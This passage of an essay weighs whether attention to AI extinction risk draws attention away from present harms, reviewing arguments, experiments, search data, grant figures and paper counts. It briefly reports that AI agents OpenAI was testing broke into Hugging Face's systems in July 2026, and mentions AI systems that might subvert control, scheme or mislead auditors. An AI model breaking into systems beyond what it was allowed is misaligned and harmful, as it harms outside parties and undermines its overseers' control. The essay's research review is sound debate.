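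Narayanan's position left more room for concern about extinction than Raji's "sci-fi narrative" did. He, Lazar and Jeremy Howard were hardly neutral about the extinction statement, but their essay said that possible extreme risks should be part of the conversation about AI, though they "should not dominate it". They put present harms first, partly because they saw little reason to believe that a society that fails to deal with those could handle worse ones.

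Raji and Krueger could sign the same paragraph because it does not rank risks. The committee would presumably have lost Krueger and Chan if it had added a sentence calling extinction risk a distraction, and some of its best-known signatories if it had added one endorsing the concern.

When Nelson shared the statement, she was similarly broad, calling both present harms and uncertain future risks urgent. She was citing the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study, whose members came from different sectors and disciplines. VentureBeat reported that the group also thought it "necessary and possible" to address the many concerns that AI and its growing power raised. The group's phrase "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" could include human extinction, but it could equally mean mass unemployment or a flood of fake news before an election. Neither Nelson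 nor the group said which they meant.

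## Does attention to extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Attention to extinction probably doesn't draw much attention away from present harms, based on the evidence so far, but there is little good data on where a shift would matter most, such as in regulators' time and foundations' budgets. The FAccT statement takes no position on this.

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that present harms are more urgent than extinction, that AI companies benefit when people talk about extinction, and that such talk reduces action on present harms. Only the third is the distraction argument. It is a claim about cause and effect, so it could be false even if the other two are true. Even if it is true, reducing a high risk of extinction may be worth some loss of attention to present harms such as biased hiring software.

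### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the distraction argument into premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
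- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians aim their legislation at possible future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. If both premises are true, then talk of existential risk does distract from dealing with those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect was happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about existential risk. Executives dominate policy discussions in other industries too, usually by playing down risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed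 one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they allowed that some distraction was possible.

Newsom is no longer a good example of a politician who avoids the subject of catastrophic risk, because in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a law about such risks from the most advanced models. His signing it doesn't show that present harms received less attention. Also, Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

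Blake Richards and three co-authors made a simpler argument for the same conclusion in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. This is true, but the conclusion also requires that the attention now going to extinction would otherwise have gone to present harms. It might have gone to something unrelated to AI. Talk of extinction might also bring new people into AI policy, some of whom then take an interest in present harms, such as those from hiring software. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defends a view of this kind in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

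To tell whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, researchers need to compare the attention those harms get with the attention they would have received otherwise. Suppose newspapers went from 100 articles a month on biased algorithms to 120, but would have reached 150 if nobody had mentioned extinction. Talk of extinction would then have reduced coverage by 30 articles a month, even though coverage rose. Researchers can't observe the 150, so they can only estimate it.

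### The case for putting present harms first

Lazar and colleagues made the best argument about urgency, which they published on the day the extinction statement appeared. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signers believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. Lazar and colleagues inferred that most signers thought the danger would need a further scientific advance, which nobody could predict. Meanwhile, AI was already doing harm that people could reduce.

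This is a strong argument against putting extinction first, though CAIS asked only for it to be "a global priority" alongside others. The argument also depends on the dangerous systems being some way off. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Such incidents make it harder to equate "present" harms with bias and "future" ones with loss of control.

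*Nature*'s editors were more dismissive, comparing talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" in an editorial of 29 June 2023. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints their two main objections. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that the same image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

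The editors gave no data for either effect. Two weeks earlier, the European Parliament had approved its version of the AI Act, including a ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. That is not much evidence against their view, because the EU had been working on the Act since 2021, long before extinction became a popular subject.

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity. By that standard, anyone who wants to set the risk aside has to be extremely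 confident that the disaster won't happen.

One objection is that people could use this rule to block almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answered that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His rule is a good reply to the *Nature* editors, who called warnings about extinction "fearmongering". It is a much weaker reply to Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who wanted precautions against risks that had not yet appeared. The rule also does not tell a government how to divide a budget.

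Lazar and colleagues wrote that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement were the people best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that the regulations they had proposed would entrench them further. This may well be right. For instance, a large company can absorb the cost of a licensing scheme more easily than a start-up.

Companies took both sides of this debate. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk. Their companies also stood to gain if governments dropped the idea of strict rules for the most advanced models. A company's stake in an argument is poor evidence about whether the argument is correct.

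In July 2023, Lazar and Nelson made a different complaint, about AI safety's technical agenda. The UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and they argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit both current and potential dangers. Lazar explains this approach in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying AI's risks within the wider systems of people and technology around it.

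That is an argument about how to spend money for AI safety, and it does not require moving the money elsewhere. That November, Lazar co-organised a meeting where safety researchers talked with researchers on fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting.

Lazar and Nelson pointed out staff cuts in teams working on current harms. These cuts are the closest thing in these essays to an actual trade-off. But technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff in 2022 and 2023, so the cuts may have had nothing to do with safety research.

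A subtler version of the distraction argument is that attention to extinction changes the terms of the debate. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety had to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023) objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that her speech, though it named current harms, still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". If Chen is right, counting how often politicians mention bias would not reveal this change.

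### Shared causes and shared remedies

Brauner and Chan thought that present harms and extinction risk share some causes. One is that developers do not know how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Another is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability. They gave the example of the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

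They proposed four remedies:

- democratic oversight of the computing power and data that AI companies use
- independent audits, which had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might later catch systems that subvert human control
- meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI in very risky applications such as lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety, transparency and research on social impacts, and less for making systems smarter

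The comparison of causes is persuasive up to a point. The developers of the healthcare algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied gave it the wrong target, and many safety researchers fear the same mistake in a far more capable system. But patients' records were enough to expose the algorithm's fault. A system trying to mislead its auditors would be much harder to check, and researchers who work on that problem need different skills.

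The remedies overlap less than the causes do. Human oversight of critical decisions would help with both kinds of risk. Monitoring large amounts of computing power would help with the most advanced models, but would do nothing about the race-based kidney formula, which takes very little computing power to run. Audits can serve both purposes, but time spent testing whether a model can copy itself leaves less time to test it for bias. Brauner and Chan conceded that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Swoboda and colleagues gave the example of removing bias from training data, which might be a priority for present harms but useless against extinction.

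Present harms could also contribute to a later catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes ways existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse through their effects on society and politics. If that is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. A government could still fund work on one and neglect the other.

### Policy, searches and grants

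In late 2023, Erich Grunewald made an early attempt to test the causal claim. He works in AI governance and described himself as closer to the side concerned with existential risk. He looked at policy, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants, and the parallel with environmentalism. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his findings.

The policy evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together.

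The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better suited to present harms. That is a reasonable defence, and the summit might not have happened without the alarm about advanced AI. But ministers have limited time at such a meeting, and extinction and related risks took up most of it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

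Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright (95% confidence interval −0.4 to −0.1) and a rise of 0.3 in searches for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League (0.1 to 0.5). These effects are modest, since a rise of 0.3 would take a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks. He could not distinguish most of the other effects from zero.

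Searches about copyright show why the missing comparison matters. They rose by 1.3 standard deviations after existential risk became a popular subject, but Grunewald's model implies that they would have risen more if it had not. The model allows for general interest in AI but assumes that nothing else affected searches for both topics, an assumption he acknowledged was unlikely to hold. A lawsuit or a film release could easily affect searches about copyright.

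The Ford Foundation increased its annual funding for two groups that work on present harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

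These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding for the best-known organisations. They provide little evidence about small ones, or about later years, since foundations often take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities. Some foundations may even have given money in response to the distraction argument, to protect work they thought was losing out.

### Public opinion

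Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They then asked participants what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

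Reading about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. It did not make them less likely to think that AI could cause immediate harms. Their ratings for immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In every group in the June experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

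One result supports the distraction argument, but it was probably a fluke. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as big as May's is unlikely. A change in design may also explain the difference, since participants in June rated every statement, while those in May rated one of each kind.

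Mowshowitz took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study is good evidence about how people react to a few headlines, but months of news coverage could affect them differently. Ratings are also a poor way to detect competition, because a person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten. A foundation can't spend the same money on both problems, and a regulator with twenty staff can't assign all of them to both. Officials could move half their staff from bias to something else even if public concern about bias stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted.

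Officials may be easier to distract than the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that talk of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rose when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, so they were looking for effective messages. If they are right, talk of extinction does little to hold most voters' attention, but a few well-known scientists can get a meeting with a prime minister without first persuading voters.

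### The research literature

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for a split between AI safety and AI ethics in 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Within five co-authorship links, a safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the field labels had been random.

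The separation is real, but some of the headline findings exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the two fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration is an ordinary feature of co-author networks. By their keyword measure, about half of the authors in the network had done some work in both fields.

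There is little open hostility in the papers either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 safety and ethics papers by how they treated the other field. About 95% did not engage with it, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and only 32 were confrontational. Kasirzadeh, who signed both 2023 statements, favours more work on problems the fields share.

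None of this shows that attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms. Two groups of researchers can both grow, or one can take the other's funding, regardless of how closely they work together.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, come closer to testing this because they measured how research on safety and ethics grew. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7%, and their number nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. At the seven mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing, safety had overtaken ethics by 2025, by 6.4% of papers to 4.2%.

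Silva and Oduro say that the ethics share at mainstream conferences fell to 4.2%, but their counts suggest that it was only about 3% in 2020, so any fall must have been from a peak after that year. They also found that ethics research "did not retreat" into its own conferences. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 a year, which kept them at roughly the same share of ethics research. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had not become so popular, but these counts can't show whether it would have.

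Most of the growth in safety research was on topics other than extinction. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 (1.3%) were on the topics most directly tied to catastrophe: controlling AI systems that might resist, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological weapons. Almost three-quarters were on understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Some of the researchers were surely worried about extinction, and the count leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophe appears. Even so, a paper on stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers addresses a present harm.

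Silva and Oduro's complaint about what the new research leaves out is better supported. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the safety papers named Black communities. Part of the gap comes from Silva and Oduro's definitions, which classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. The gap also doesn't show that safety research drew anyone away from studying these harms. Showing that would require tracking researchers or grants from one field to the other, which neither Silva and Oduro nor Roytburg and Miller did.
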